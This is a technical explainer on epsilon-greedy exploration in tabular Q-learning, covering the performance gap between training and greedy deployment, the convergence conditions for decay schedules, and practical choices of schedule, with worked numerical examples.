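# Epsilon-greedy exploration schedules in Q-learning and the gap between training and deployed performance

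## Q-learning, epsilon-greedy exploration and the deployment gap

Q-learning is a method of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. For each action available in each situation, the agent keeps an estimate of how much reward the action will lead to, and it updates that estimate every time it tries the action there. Christopher Watkins introduced the method in 1989, and Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to the correct values as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every situation.

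That condition forces the agent to take some actions that look inferior. The usual method is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent acts at random with probability epsilon and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. Epsilon usually starts high and shrinks during training. After training, the people who deploy the agent commonly remove the random actions or leave only a few. The deployed agent therefore behaves slightly differently from the agent that was scored in training, and the training score can understate or overstate its performance. On a narrow bridge where one wrong step is fatal, an agent that has learned the task perfectly still fails almost a quarter of its crossings at an epsilon of 0.1, but none once the random actions stop. On other tasks, the random actions were helping the agent, and it does worse without them.

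### The task and its values

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, and the rewards. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state holds everything that matters for the future, regardless of how the agent got there. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Many tasks are divided into episodes, which begin in a start state and end in a terminal state such as a goal or a crash.

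The agent's objective is the expected return, the sum of future rewards with later ones marked down:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 distant rewards count almost in full. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) presents a browser tool for teaching Q-learning on a grid of 25 cells. The shortest route to the goal takes eight steps, with a reward of −0.1 for each of the first seven and 10 for the last. Without discounting, the return is 9.3. With γ at 0.95 it is 6.38, mostly because the final reward is discounted seven times, to 6.98.

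The value of a state under a policy, V(s), is the expected return from s when the agent follows that policy. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s, whatever the policy would have chosen, and follows the policy from then on. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state. An agent that knew the optimal policy's Q-values could act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state. It would not need a model of where actions lead, which is why Q-values are learned rather than state values.

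The term "Q-value" has two uses that are easy to confuse. The true Q-values of a policy are facts about the MDP, while the learned Q-values are the estimates in the agent's table, which may be wrong. The greedy policy always takes the action with the highest learned Q-value, even when errors in the table make that action a poor choice.

### The update

After each step the agent corrects one entry of the table. Suppose that in state s it took action a, received reward r and arrived in state s′. It then sets

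Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × ( r + γ × max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) )

where max_b means the largest entry over all actions b in the new state, and α (alpha), the learning rate, fixes how far the old estimate moves. The target of the move is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best entry in the new state. Watkins and Dayan wrote the same rule as a weighted average, with weight 1 − α on the old entry and α on the target.

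With Jueng's default settings, α = 0.3 and γ = 0.95, and a table that starts at zero, the agent's first step onto the goal raises the entry for that move from 0 to 0.3 × 10 = 3. The target is just the reward of 10, because no reward follows a terminal state. In the next episode, the agent enters the cell beside the goal from one cell further back. It has tried this move once before and received a reward of −0.1, so the entry is −0.03. The target is now −0.1 + 0.95 × 3 = 2.75, which is 2.78 above the old entry, so the new entry is −0.03 + 0.3 × 2.78 = 0.804. The goal's reward now raises the value of a move one cell further back, and later visits extend its effect to earlier moves.

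A move into a wall leaves the agent where it was, so s′ is the same state as s, and the update uses the highest Q-value in the agent's own cell. Jueng's tool flags these bumps because this otherwise goes unnoticed. Bumps also matter on the bridge.

Because the update uses the maximum, the agent moves its estimate towards the best entry in the new state even if its next action there is random. Q-learning is therefore an off-policy method, meaning that it can learn about a policy other than the one acting. Sarsa, its on-policy relative, updates towards the value of the next action actually taken, random or not. In Jueng's own check of the tool on a small task, the agent trained for 50,000 episodes with epsilon fixed at 0.3 and a learning rate that shrank with each visit. Over ten such runs, the greedy action matched an optimal one in 98.5% of non-terminal states on average. The disagreements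 were in cells far from the start, which the agent seldom entered. The agent thus learned a nearly optimal policy while drawing three actions in ten at random, although it had only about a 6% chance of getting through the eight steps of the shortest route without a random draw.

### Acting at random with probability epsilon

With probability epsilon (ε in formulas) the agent draws its action uniformly from all the actions, and the greedy action is one of them. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook of the field, spell out what follows. If |A| is the number of actions, each non-greedy action has probability ε/|A|, and the greedy action has probability

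1 − ε + ε/|A|.

With four actions and an epsilon of 0.1, the agent takes the greedy action 92.5% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time.

Definitions of epsilon-greedy vary. *Slow Feature Analysis on Markov Chains from Goal-Directed Behavior* (2025) uses a variant that excludes the greedy action from the random draw, and calls the parameter ζ (zeta). The two rules differ most at a value of 1, where the standard rule chooses uniformly among all actions and the variant never chooses the greedy one. At small values they differ only in scale, so with four actions an epsilon of 0.1 is equivalent to a zeta of 0.075. Anyone copying a setting from one code base to another should check which rule it refers to.

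Sutton and Barto use a simpler problem to show why an agent needs random actions and how they reduce its reward. The problem has only one state, and the agent chooses repeatedly among ten actions with noisy rewards. They averaged results over 2,000 randomly generated problems, with 1,000 choices in each. A purely greedy agent found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, its first samples of the best action had been disappointing and it never went back to it. Its average reward levelled off at about 1 per step, compared with a best possible average of about 1.55. An agent with an epsilon of 0.1 usually found the best action, but it never took that action more than 91% of the time, because 1 − 0.1 + 0.1/10 = 0.91. Only a lower epsilon can raise that limit, but an agent with an epsilon of 0.01 learned more slowly at first.

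Because Q-learning is off-policy, an agent can in principle train with an epsilon of 1 throughout and then deploy the greedy policy, but purely random actions may hardly ever reach the states worth learning about. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) describes a chain of states in which two actions lead away from the goal and one leads towards it. Starting from the far end, an agent that chooses uniformly needs 3 × (2ⁿ − n − 1) steps on average to reach the goal, where n sets the length of the chain. With n at 50, that is about 10¹⁵ steps. An agent that mostly follows its current estimates returns quickly to the edge of what it has already learned, so it takes its random actions in more useful places.

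### Training, greedy and deployed policies

At any moment in training, one table of learned Q-values gives at least two policies. The training policy, which is epsilon-greedy, generates the experience and the training score, and it changes as the table and epsilon change. The greedy policy can be read from the same table at any time, but it may never run for a whole episode until someone tests it. Sutton and Barto call these the behaviour policy and the target policy, respectively.

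The deployed policy is the one that runs after training stops, and choosing it is a separate decision. It may be greedy, or it may keep exploring with an epsilon above zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises keeping exploration in training distinct from exploration in evaluation. It notes that evaluation usually runs either a greedy policy or one with a small epsilon, depending on the benchmark's protocol, so two published scores for the same Q-table can describe different behaviour.

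A well-known example in the *Q-learning* section of Sutton and Barto's book shows that the epsilon-greedy policy used in training can perform worse than the greedy policy it learns. The agent must walk from a start to a goal along the edge of a cliff. Each step gives a reward of -1, and a step over the edge gives -100 and puts the agent back at the start. With epsilon at 0.1, Q-learning learns the values of the shortest path, which runs right along the edge, but keeps falling off because of its random actions. It therefore scores worse in training than Sarsa, which learns a longer and safer route, even though Q-learning's greedy policy follows the best path.

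### The deployment gap and its formula

The deployment gap is the greedy policy's expected return minus the expected return of the epsilon-greedy policy built on the same Q-values. For tasks that the agent either completes or fails, completion rates can replace returns. Both policies must use the same Q-values so that the gap measures only the effect of removing the random actions. The difference between the final greedy agent's score and the average score over a whole training run also includes the improvement of the Q-table during training.

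An exact expression for the gap in return follows from a result of Kakade and Langford known as the performance difference lemma. It compares any two policies by way of the advantage, which for a policy g is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

with V and Q the true values of g. The advantage is what the agent gains or loses by taking action a once in state s and following g afterwards, relative to following g from the outset. Let another policy π start from state s₀. The lemma, in the unscaled form that Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, uses, is then

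return of π − return of g = 1/(1 − γ) × average of A(s, a).

The average is over states drawn from the discounted state distribution of π and actions drawn from π in those states. The distribution gives state s the weight (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ × P(the agent is in s at step t), so states the agent visits earlier and more often get more weight. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to one.

*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives the proof in a few lines. When the agent follows π, the expected advantage at step t equals the expectation of rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), where rₜ is the reward for the action taken at that step. Each step's expression is multiplied by γᵗ, and the results are added up. The rewards sum to the return of π. The value terms cancel in pairs, except for the first, −V(s₀), which is minus the return of g, and the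 last, which discounting shrinks to zero.

Now let g be the greedy policy and let π be the epsilon-greedy policy on the same table. In any state, with probability 1 − ε the agent does exactly what g would do, and the advantage of doing so is zero. With probability ε it draws uniformly, and the average advantage of a uniform draw is the mean of Q(s, a) over the actions, minus V(s). Putting this into the lemma and reversing the sign gives

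gap = ε/(1 − γ) × average over s of ( V(s) − mean over a of Q(s, a) ),

where s still follows the discounted state distribution of the epsilon-greedy policy.

The bracket is the loss from one random draw in state s. It is close to zero if every action is about equally good, and large if one action in four ends in disaster. The fraction in front reflects how many such draws the agent makes within its horizon. Since 1/(1 − γ) is 20 when γ is 0.95 and 100 when γ is 0.99, the same epsilon and average loss per draw produce five times the total loss on the longer horizon. The total loss is not quite proportional to epsilon, because the states in the average also depend on epsilon. An agent that acts at random more often visits different states, where the loss from a random draw may be larger or smaller.

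If g is optimal, the gap cannot be negative. An optimal policy takes an action with the highest true Q-value in every state, so V(s) is the maximum of Q(s, a) over the actions, and the mean of Q(s, a) cannot exceed it. Every term in the average is therefore zero or positive. The gap is zero only if the actions are equally good in every state that the epsilon-greedy policy reaches. An agent with a fixed epsilon therefore generally still has a positive gap, however accurate its table becomes.

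The argument depends on g being optimal. An imperfect greedy policy takes the action with the highest *learned* Q-value, but that action's true Q-value may be below the mean. If this happens in states with enough weight, the gap becomes negative, and the greedy policy performs worse than the epsilon-greedy policy used in training.

### The bridge

A bridge of ten cells in a row illustrates these quantities. The agent starts on the first cell and has four actions. One moves it forward a cell, two move it into a wall, so it stays where it is, and the fourth drops it off the bridge and ends the episode. Moving forward from the tenth cell completes the crossing and gives a reward of 1. Every other step gives a reward of 0.

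The natural score here is the completion rate, the share of episodes in which the agent gets across. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, study how to learn this quantity directly. In their algorithm, the goal has value 1, every other terminal state has value 0, and there is no discount. They prove that the algorithm converges if the agent cannot stay in non-terminal states forever. The bridge violates this condition because the agent can keep bumping into a wall. Without a discount, a bump loses nothing, so bumping and advancing both have a Q-value of 1 and the agent has no reason to prefer advancing. Chang and Bansal point to a standard remedy, which is to merge each region where the agent can stay forever into a single state. On the bridge, it is simpler to train with a discount factor below 1, which makes a bump slightly worse than a step forward,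 and to use the completion rate only for scoring. The optimal policy is then to go forward in every cell. Suppose the agent has learned this policy.

Followed greedily, this policy completes every crossing. With random actions, the agent moves forward at each step with probability 1 − ε + ε/4 = 1 − 0.75ε, bumps into a wall with probability 0.5ε, and falls with probability 0.25ε. A bump merely postpones the outcome, so the chance of eventually crossing a cell is the chance of moving forward given that the agent does not bump:

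(1 − 0.75ε)/(1 − 0.5ε).

Ten cells require ten such successes, and the completion rate is the tenth power of this fraction.

| Epsilon | Chance of falling, per step | Chance of crossing one cell | Completion rate | Deployment gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5% | 97.4% | 76.6% | 23.4 |
| 0.05 | 1.25% | 98.7% | 87.9% | 12.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.25% | 99.7% | 97.5% | 2.5 |
| 0 (greedy) | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

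The gap formula gives the same figures. Completion is not discounted, so the average over discounted states becomes a sum over the steps of an episode, and the factor 1/(1 − γ) drops out. From every cell, the greedy policy completes the episode with probability 1. That probability is still 1 after a step forward or either bump, but 0 after a fall, so its mean over the four actions is 0.75, and a random action lowers it by 0.25 on average. At an epsilon of 0.1, an episode lasts 9.36 steps on average, slightly under ten because some episodes end early in a fall. The gap is therefore 0.1 × 0.25 × 9.36 = 0.234, as in the table.

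For small epsilon an episode lasts close to ten steps, so the gap is roughly 2.5 times epsilon. This estimate is right at an epsilon of 0.01 (2.5 points) and somewhat too high at 0.1 (25 points). Episode length matters as much as epsilon, so even a very small epsilon may cause many failures when episodes are long. On a bridge of a hundred cells, an epsilon of 0.01 lowers the completion rate to 77.8%, about the same as an epsilon of 0.1 on ten cells.

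With γ at 0.95, the agent with an epsilon of 0.1 gets 74.6% of the greedy policy's discounted return. That is two points below its completion rate of 76.6%, because each bump delays the reward. Misreading epsilon makes a larger difference. If the 0.1 is really a zeta, meaning the random draw never selects the forward action, the completion rate is 69.5%.

The table can also be read as a training curve. If the agent's Q-values are already right when epsilon is 0.1, decaying epsilon to 0.01 raises the training score from 76.6% to 97.5%. The rising curve looks like learning, even though the greedy policy has not changed.

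## What the convergence theorems require of a decay schedule

In the bridge example, the agent had already learned the right Q-values, so lowering epsilon only raised its training score. In practice, an agent lowers epsilon while it is still learning, so the decay schedule (the rule that sets epsilon at each step, episode or visit to a state) also determines how much evidence the agent collects about actions that look inferior. Convergence theorems give conditions under which the Q-table eventually becomes correct. Many schedules meet these conditions, but one of the most common does not.

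### The 1992 theorem

Watkins and Dayan proved that, with probability 1, every entry of the table converges to the optimal policy's Q-value if four conditions hold:

- The rewards are bounded, so some fixed number exceeds the size of every reward.
- The agent stores its Q-values in a lookup table, with a separate entry for each pair of state and action.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
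- For each pair, the learning rates lie between 0 and 1, their sum is infinite, and the sum of their squares is finite.

The theorem covers finite MDPs with a discount factor below 1. Watkins and Dayan also sketch an extension to undiscounted tasks, but only if every episode eventually ends whatever the agent does, which rules out the bridge. The theorem also assumes a lookup table, because Q-learning may fail to converge with other representations, such as neural networks.

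The learning rates must sum to infinity, and their squares must have a finite sum. After several updates, an entry's starting value has weight (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)(1 − α₃)…, which shrinks to zero only if the rates sum to infinity. Otherwise the arbitrary initial table permanently affects the learned values. The finite sum of squares makes the noise from random rewards and transitions average out. A learning rate of 1/(i + 1) at the i-th try of a pair meets both conditions, because the rates sum to infinity and their squares to about 0.64. A constant learning rate of 0.3, the default in Jueng's tool, fails the second condition, so in a task with random outcomes the entries keep fluctuating around their correct values.

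Epsilon is not in the list, so a schedule matters to the theorem only through the third condition, the infinite number of tries. Watkins and Dayan do not require the agent's experience to form a continuous path, so one recorded step may end in one state and the next begin in another. They call the infinite number of tries a strong condition, but add that no method could be guaranteed to find an optimal policy under a weaker one in a random environment, where any finite number of samples can be misleading.

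### The proof as a card game

In their proof, Watkins and Dayan construct an artificial MDP, the action-replay process, from the agent's own records. They explain it as a card game. Each card lists the state, action, reward, next state and learning rate from one step of experience. The cards are stacked in order, with the newest on top and a card with the initial Q-values at the bottom.

A player of this game is in some state s, at some height in the deck, and chooses an action a. The player searches down the deck for a card that records action a in state s, then flips a coin whose probability of heads is the learning rate on that card. If the coin lands heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the next state written on it, and continues with only the cards below. If it lands tails, the player discards the card and keeps searching. If the search reaches the bottom card,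 the game ends and the player receives the initial Q-value for s and a.

In Jueng's grid, the agent moved towards the cell beside the goal for the second time, with a learning rate of 0.3, and the entry for that move rose from −0.03 to 0.804. In the card game, the coin for that move's newest card lands heads with probability 0.3. The card then gives a reward of −0.1 and leads to a state where the best action is worth 3, for a total of 2.75 after discounting. The coin lands tails with probability 0.7, and the older cards are worth −0.03. The average is 0.3 × 2.75 − 0.7 × 0.03 = 0.804, which matches the new entry in the table.

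This holds in general. Placing a new card on the deck changes the value of only one state-action pair, and the coin mixes the old value with the new target in the same proportions as the update rule. By induction, the table after n steps contains the exact optimal values of the game played from height n. The table is therefore always correct for some MDP, and the rest of the proof must show that this MDP comes to resemble the real task.

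Watkins and Dayan show in four steps that the card game's optimal values approach those of the real task. First, because of the discount, only a limited number of early moves appreciably affect the value. Second, a player who starts high enough in a large deck is very unlikely to fall to the oldest cards within those moves, because the learning rates sum to infinity and so some coin will almost surely land heads before then. Third, high in the deck, the chance of each next state and the average reward approach their true values, because the cards record independent samples of the real task. Fourth, small errors in these quantities cause only small errors in the value, which grow at most with the square of the number of moves. Since the table entries are the game's optimal values, they also approach the optimal values of the task. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*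 (Regehr and Ayoub, 2021) gives a modern, nearly self-contained proof.

The cards do not record whether the agent chose an action randomly or greedily, so the training policy can stay random forever without changing what the Q-value estimates converge to. Chang and Bansal's algorithm therefore keeps epsilon fixed. Their guarantee applies to the estimates and the greedy policies, but the epsilon-greedy policy itself stays below the optimum. An agent that crosses the bridge with epsilon fixed at 0.1 and a suitable learning rate will learn the correct discounted Q-values, but it will continue to fail 23.4% of its crossings in training.

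### Schedules that also make the training policy optimal

A guarantee about the table is enough for someone who will discard the training policy. It is not enough if the agent's performance during training matters, as it does for an agent that learns while in service. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, gave conditions for the training policy to converge as well. They called a policy GLIE, short for "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", if it has two properties:

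1. In every state that the agent visits infinitely often, it takes each action infinitely often.
2. In the limit, the policy is greedy with respect to the current Q-values, with probability 1.

If Q-learning uses a GLIE policy and meets the other conditions of the 1992 theorem, its Q-values converge to the optimal ones and its training policy converges to an optimal policy, so the deployment gap shrinks to zero during training. Sarsa must become greedy in the limit even for its Q-values to converge to the optimal ones, because those values include the effects of its own random actions. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) likewise states that an on-policy method needs decaying exploration to reach the unrestricted optimum, whereas the learning-rate condition requires only infinitely many visits, with or without decay.

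The first property covers only states that the agent visits infinitely often, but the 1992 theorem requires the agent to visit every state infinitely often. Singh and colleagues therefore assume that every state can be reached from every other. In an episodic task, restarting after each episode lets the agent return to earlier states. If the assumption fails, no schedule can guarantee convergence. Nanda and Chen (2025), in *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, show this with a task that has only one action, a reward of 1 at each step and a discount factor of 0, so every correct value is 1. If the agent leaves a state for good, it updates that state's value only a finite number of times, and a wrong initial value stays wrong.

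As an example of a GLIE schedule, Singh and colleagues give

ε = c/n(s), with 0 < c < 1,

where n(s) is the number of visits to state s so far. At the i-th visit, each of the |A| actions has a probability of at least c/(i|A|). These probabilities add up to infinity, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit.

The agent's choices at different visits are not independent, because each action changes the table and with it the later choices. The standard Borel–Cantelli lemma therefore does not apply, and Singh and colleagues use an extended version that works with the probability of each choice given everything that came before. It implies that the agent takes each action infinitely often in any state it visits infinitely often. Reachability then ensures that the agent visits every state infinitely often. If it visited only some of the states infinitely often, some action in one of them would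 lead outside that set with positive probability. The agent would take that action infinitely often, so it would also visit a state outside the set infinitely often, which is a contradiction. Every n(s) therefore grows without limit, and epsilon goes to zero in every state.

The upper limit on c keeps epsilon below 1 at the first visit. The same argument works for larger c if epsilon is capped at 1, and for slower decay such as 1/√n(s). It fails for 1/n(s)² because those probabilities have a finite sum.

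### Three schedules tested against the conditions

The table shows whether each of three schedules satisfies the two GLIE properties and how many random draws it produces in a state visited a million times.

| Epsilon at the n-th visit | Expected random draws in a million visits | Takes every action infinitely often | Greedy in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999ⁿ⁻¹ (exponential, no floor) | 1,000 | Not guaranteed | Yes |
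| 0.01 (fixed floor) | 10,000 | Yes | No |
| 0.9/n | 13 | Yes | Yes |

Exponential decay multiplies epsilon by a constant β below 1 at regular intervals. Starting from 1, the expected number of random draws over an endless run is

1 + β + β² + … = 1/(1 − β).

Most programs apply the factor at each step or episode rather than at each visit to a state. With β = 0.999 per step, the expected number of random draws is 1,000 in total across all states. After about 11,500 steps, the chance of any further random draw is below 1%. With β = 0.995 per episode and ten steps in each episode, the expected total is 10/0.005 = 2,000. Because these totals are finite, the Borel–Cantelli lemma implies that, with probability 1, the agent eventually stops making random draws.

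From then on the agent is purely greedy. If a good action's entry is too low at that moment, the agent may never take that action again, and the entry then never changes. The greedy agents in Sutton and Barto's ten-action problem got stuck in the same way. In a state with four actions and β = 0.9 per visit, an action that is never greedy has about a 7% chance of never being tried at all, even over infinitely many visits.

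A floor on epsilon prevents this. As long as epsilon stays at or above some minimum ε_min, each action has a probability of at least ε_min/|A| at every visit, whatever the Q-table contains. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) proves that, with such a floor, every sequence of labelled events attainable within the episode limit occurs infinitely often with probability 1. But if a program cuts every episode off after 100 steps, the agent cannot reach a state that is 101 steps from the start, however high the floor is.

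The drawback of a floor is that the training policy never becomes greedy. On the bridge, a floor of 0.01 holds the training completion rate at 97.5% however long training continues. Singh and colleagues say that lasting exploration keeps the agent able to adapt, whereas an agent whose exploration decays adapts more and more slowly. But they also find it odd to combine lasting exploration with a learning rate that decays to zero, because in the limit the agent still explores but can no longer learn from what it finds.

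The third schedule meets both conditions but hardly explores. With c = 0.9, the expected number of random draws in a million visits is 0.9 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000,000) = 0.9 × 14.39, or about 13. Nearly seven of them fall in the first thousand visits, and each further tenfold increase in visits adds only about two. With four actions, each non-greedy action gets about three tries, far too few to judge an action with noisy results, and one that is never greedy has nearly a 4% chance of getting none. The training score on the bridge is still excellent, because once the agent has learned to go forward, random draws cause only some 32 falls in a million crossings.

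An exponential schedule with β = 0.99999 per visit breaks the infinite-visit condition, yet it makes about 100,000 random draws in the same million visits. In any run of realistic length, it collects far more evidence than the schedule with the proof. The conditions concern behavior after infinite time, so we can infer little from them about a Q-table after a million steps. An agent can also fail them and still succeed in practice. Singh and colleagues list several successful agents that learned without explicit exploration, including the best backgammon program of the time and an elevator control system. A narrower, practical argument against pure exponential decay is that it fixes the total amount of exploration in advance, so an agent that has not learned enough when exploration runs out gains nothing from a longer run. A small floor on ε removes that limit. It lowers the training score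 by a known amount, but the greedy policy does not incur that loss after deployment.

The wrong learning rate can undo the guarantee of the c/n(s) schedule. The rate must depend on how many times each state-action pair has been tried, not on how many times the state has been visited. If a program sets α = 1/n(s) instead, then at the n-th visit the agent takes a particular non-greedy action with probability 0.9/(4n), and the update has a learning rate of 1/n. The expected sum of that action's learning rates is 0.225 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = 0.37, which is finite, so the initial error in its Q-value may never disappear.

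The second detail is the counter for epsilon. Some programs use 0.9/t, where t counts all training steps. This is safe in states the agent reaches regularly, but it can fail when the greedy policy leads elsewhere and the agent needs two particular random actions in a row to discover something valuable. With four actions to choose from, the chance of that at step t is (0.9/(4t))². These chances sum to only 0.083 over all steps, so the agent probably never makes the discovery. A separate counter for each state keeps epsilon high in states the agent has seldom visited, and the guarantee holds. If epsilon decays as 1/tᵈ on a single counter and the agent needs k particular random actions in a row, the chances have an infinite sum only if d × k is at most 1, so ten such actions would require d to be at most 0.1.

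### Error after a finite number of steps

Nanda and Chen derived bounds that hold after any number of steps. They study Q-learning with a training policy that depends on the current table, and they call this "on-policy sampling", although the update still uses the maximum and is off-policy in the usual sense. The learning rate α and epsilon are constant in their main theorems, and all rewards lie between −1 and 1. Let eₖ be the largest error in any entry of the table after k steps. Their first theorem is

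E[eₖ²] ≤ 3e₀²(1 − αc₁)ᵏ + c₂α + c₃α² log⁴(c₄/α),

for learning rates small enough that αc₁ is below 1. The first term is the influence of the initial table, which shrinks geometrically. The other two are noise, and they do not shrink with k. This is the price of a constant learning rate, which the 1992 theorem excludes. A smaller α lowers the noise but slows the first term.

Epsilon enters through the constants. The speed of the first term depends on

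c₁ = ½ × (ε/|A|)ʳ × μδ(1 − γ).

The quantities r, μ and δ describe how easily a fixed reference policy explores the task. μ is the smallest long-run share of time that this policy spends in any state. If the policy is made to stand still half of the time to avoid cycles, then after r steps it has a probability of at least δ of being in any given state, wherever it started. The exponent r makes the bound very sensitive to epsilon. If the agent crosses the bridge repeatedly, it needs nine steps to get from the first cell to the tenth, so r is at least 9 and halving epsilon divides c₁ by at least 512.

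At an epsilon of 0.1, the factor (ε/|A|)⁹ is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, and the first term of the bound takes more than 10¹⁴ steps to fall appreciably. The bound is this pessimistic because it gives every action only its minimum probability of ε/|A|, as if the agent had to find each step by random exploration, whereas an agent that has learned a little takes many of the right steps greedily. The bound scales better with the desired accuracy. The number of steps needed to bring the expected error down to ξ is proportional to 1/ξ², apart from logarithmic factors, which is the same rate as for a fixed training policy. In Nanda and Chen's simulations, Q-learning with a changing policy did converge more slowly than with a fixed one.

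An error in the table matters only if it leads to worse actions. For the greedy policy, Nanda and Chen give the factor

loss of the greedy policy ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ) × eₖ,

where the loss is the largest difference between the optimal Q-values and the greedy policy's true Q-values. The factor has a simple origin. The greedy policy prefers an inferior action only if the table overrates that action, underrates the best one, or both. Each error is at most eₖ, so one wrong choice costs at most 2eₖ. The agent may make such a choice at every step after the first action, which gives 2eₖ(γ + γ² + γ³ + …). The factor is 18 at a discount factor of 0.9, 38 at 0.95 and 198 at 0.99.

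The actual loss can be far smaller than the bound, because a greedy choice depends only on which entry is the largest. On the bridge with γ at 0.95, the optimal Q-value of going forward from the first cell is 0.95⁹ = 0.630, and the value of bumping into the wall first is 0.599. The difference between the best and second-best actions is larger in every other cell. The greedy policy is therefore optimal once all entries are within 0.015 of their correct values, although the bound on the loss is still 38 × 0.015 = 0.57, nearly the whole value of the task. A greedy policy can become optimal long before the table has converged, but small errors in the table can still produce a poor policy if the best actions are nearly tied over a long horizon.

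The training policy has an additional loss because it keeps acting at random. Nanda and Chen bound the expected square of its total loss by

12γ²/(1 − γ)² × E[eₖ²] + 12ε²/(1 − γ)⁴ + 3τ²ν²/(1 − γ)².

The first term comes from errors in the table, the second from the random draws, and the third from a smoothing parameter τ that the exact epsilon-greedy policy lacks. The constant ν depends on the kind of smoothing. A smaller epsilon reduces the second term but slows the learning that the first term depends on. If epsilon is 1, the agent learns from uniformly random actions and never uses what it has learned.

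The second term is of little use as a numerical estimate of the deployment gap. With γ at 0.9 and epsilon at 0.05, it equals 12 × 0.0025/0.0001 = 300. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, every Q-value lies between −10 and 10, so the squared difference between two Q-values cannot exceed 400 and the bound excludes almost nothing. The bound excludes nothing once epsilon is above about 0.58 × (1 − γ). This threshold is 0.029 for γ = 0.95 and 0.006 for γ = 0.99.

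On the bridge, with γ at 0.95 and epsilon at 0.1, the second term is 19,200, and its square root is 139. The agent actually loses 0.16 from its random actions, since the greedy policy's discounted return is 0.63 and the epsilon-greedy policy gets 74.6% of that. The bound has to cover tasks in which any random draw may lose as much as any action could. The exact formula for the gap uses the average loss per draw on the task at hand, which is the quantity worth estimating in practice.

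### Exact epsilon-greedy remains open

Nanda and Chen analyse a variant of epsilon-greedy. With probability epsilon, the policy draws an action uniformly. Otherwise it draws from a softmax distribution, which gives higher probabilities to actions with higher Q-values and approaches the greedy choice as the parameter τ goes to zero. They use a softmax because the proof has to control how fast the training policy changes as the Q-table changes, and the greedy choice can change abruptly. If the two highest of four Q-values are 1.000 and 1.001 and epsilon is 0.1, a change of 0.002 in one of them can reduce an action's probability from 92.5% to 2.5%. Setting τ to zero at the end doesn't extend the result to exact epsilon-greedy, because c₃ is proportional to 1/τ² and the bound becomes infinite. Nanda and Chen leave the exact rule to future work.

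The open question concerns speed alone. The theorems of 1992 and 2000 cover exact epsilon-greedy and guarantee convergence in the limit.

Later work has extended the result without closing this gap. In *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation*, Rahul Singh, Chandak and colleagues (2026) allow epsilon to decay and prove bounds that hold with high probability. They also bound the regret, the agent's accumulated shortfall against the optimal policy during training. Their policy again mixes uniform and softmax choices, with smoothing added only to make the analysis possible.

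In October, *Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2026) gave a new bound on the number of steps ordinary Q-learning needs when its data come from a fixed behaviour policy. The bound grows in inverse proportion to the share of time the policy spends on its rarest state-action pair. A frozen epsilon-greedy policy with four actions and an epsilon of 0.01 spends at most 0.25% of its time on that pair. Learning can also be slow for reasons other than the schedule. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a learner that receives a fresh sample of every pair in every round and so does not need to explore. Even then, the best bound for Q-learning is about 1/(1 − γ) times the best bound for methods that first estimate a model of the task, or about 100 times at a discount factor of 0.99.

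The 2026 regret bound comes with an explicit schedule in which epsilon decays very slowly, roughly as 1/t^0.1, where t is the number of training steps. Epsilon is still 0.25 after a million steps and reaches 0.1 only after ten billion. The bound on regret after N steps grows roughly as N^0.9, apart from logarithmic factors, so cutting the bound on the average loss per step to a tenth takes about ten billion times as many steps. Over the first million steps, this schedule makes about 279,000 random draws, while the 0.9/n(s) schedule makes about 250 on a grid of 25 cells that the agent visits equally often. Both schedules have a convergence proof, but the first explores over a thousand times as much in this example, so the choice of decay speed has to rest on experiments.

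## Choosing the shape and speed of the decay

A decay schedule has five settings: epsilon's starting value, the shape of the decay, the counter that drives it, its duration, and the floor. The GLIE conditions in the convergence theorems restrict only the shape and the floor. Practitioners can narrow the choice before training by calculating how many random actions a schedule will produce and what the agent is likely to find with them.

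### The five settings

Most schedules start at 1.0, so the arbitrary initial Q-table has no influence on the first actions. *ε-BMC* (Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee, 2020) starts at 0.5 and cites an earlier finding that higher values bring no significant gain. That finding comes from work on bandits, such as Sutton and Barto's ten-action problem, which have a single state, so one random action can discover anything. When a discovery takes several random actions in a row, starting at 0.5 instead of 1.0 can make it many times less likely.

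The table gives the usual shapes, with e₀ for the starting value.

| Shape | Epsilon | Expected random draws |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, from e₀ to e₁ over N steps | e₀ − (e₀ − e₁) × t/N | N × (e₀ + e₁)/2 |
| Exponential, factor β | e₀ × βᵗ | e₀/(1 − β) over an endless run |
| Power, exponent d below 1 | e₀/(t + 1)ᵈ | about e₀ × N¹⁻ᵈ/(1 − d) in N steps |
| Per visit | c/n(s) | about c × (0.58 + ln n) in a state with n visits |

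An adaptive schedule has no fixed formula, because it computes epsilon from the agent's own data.

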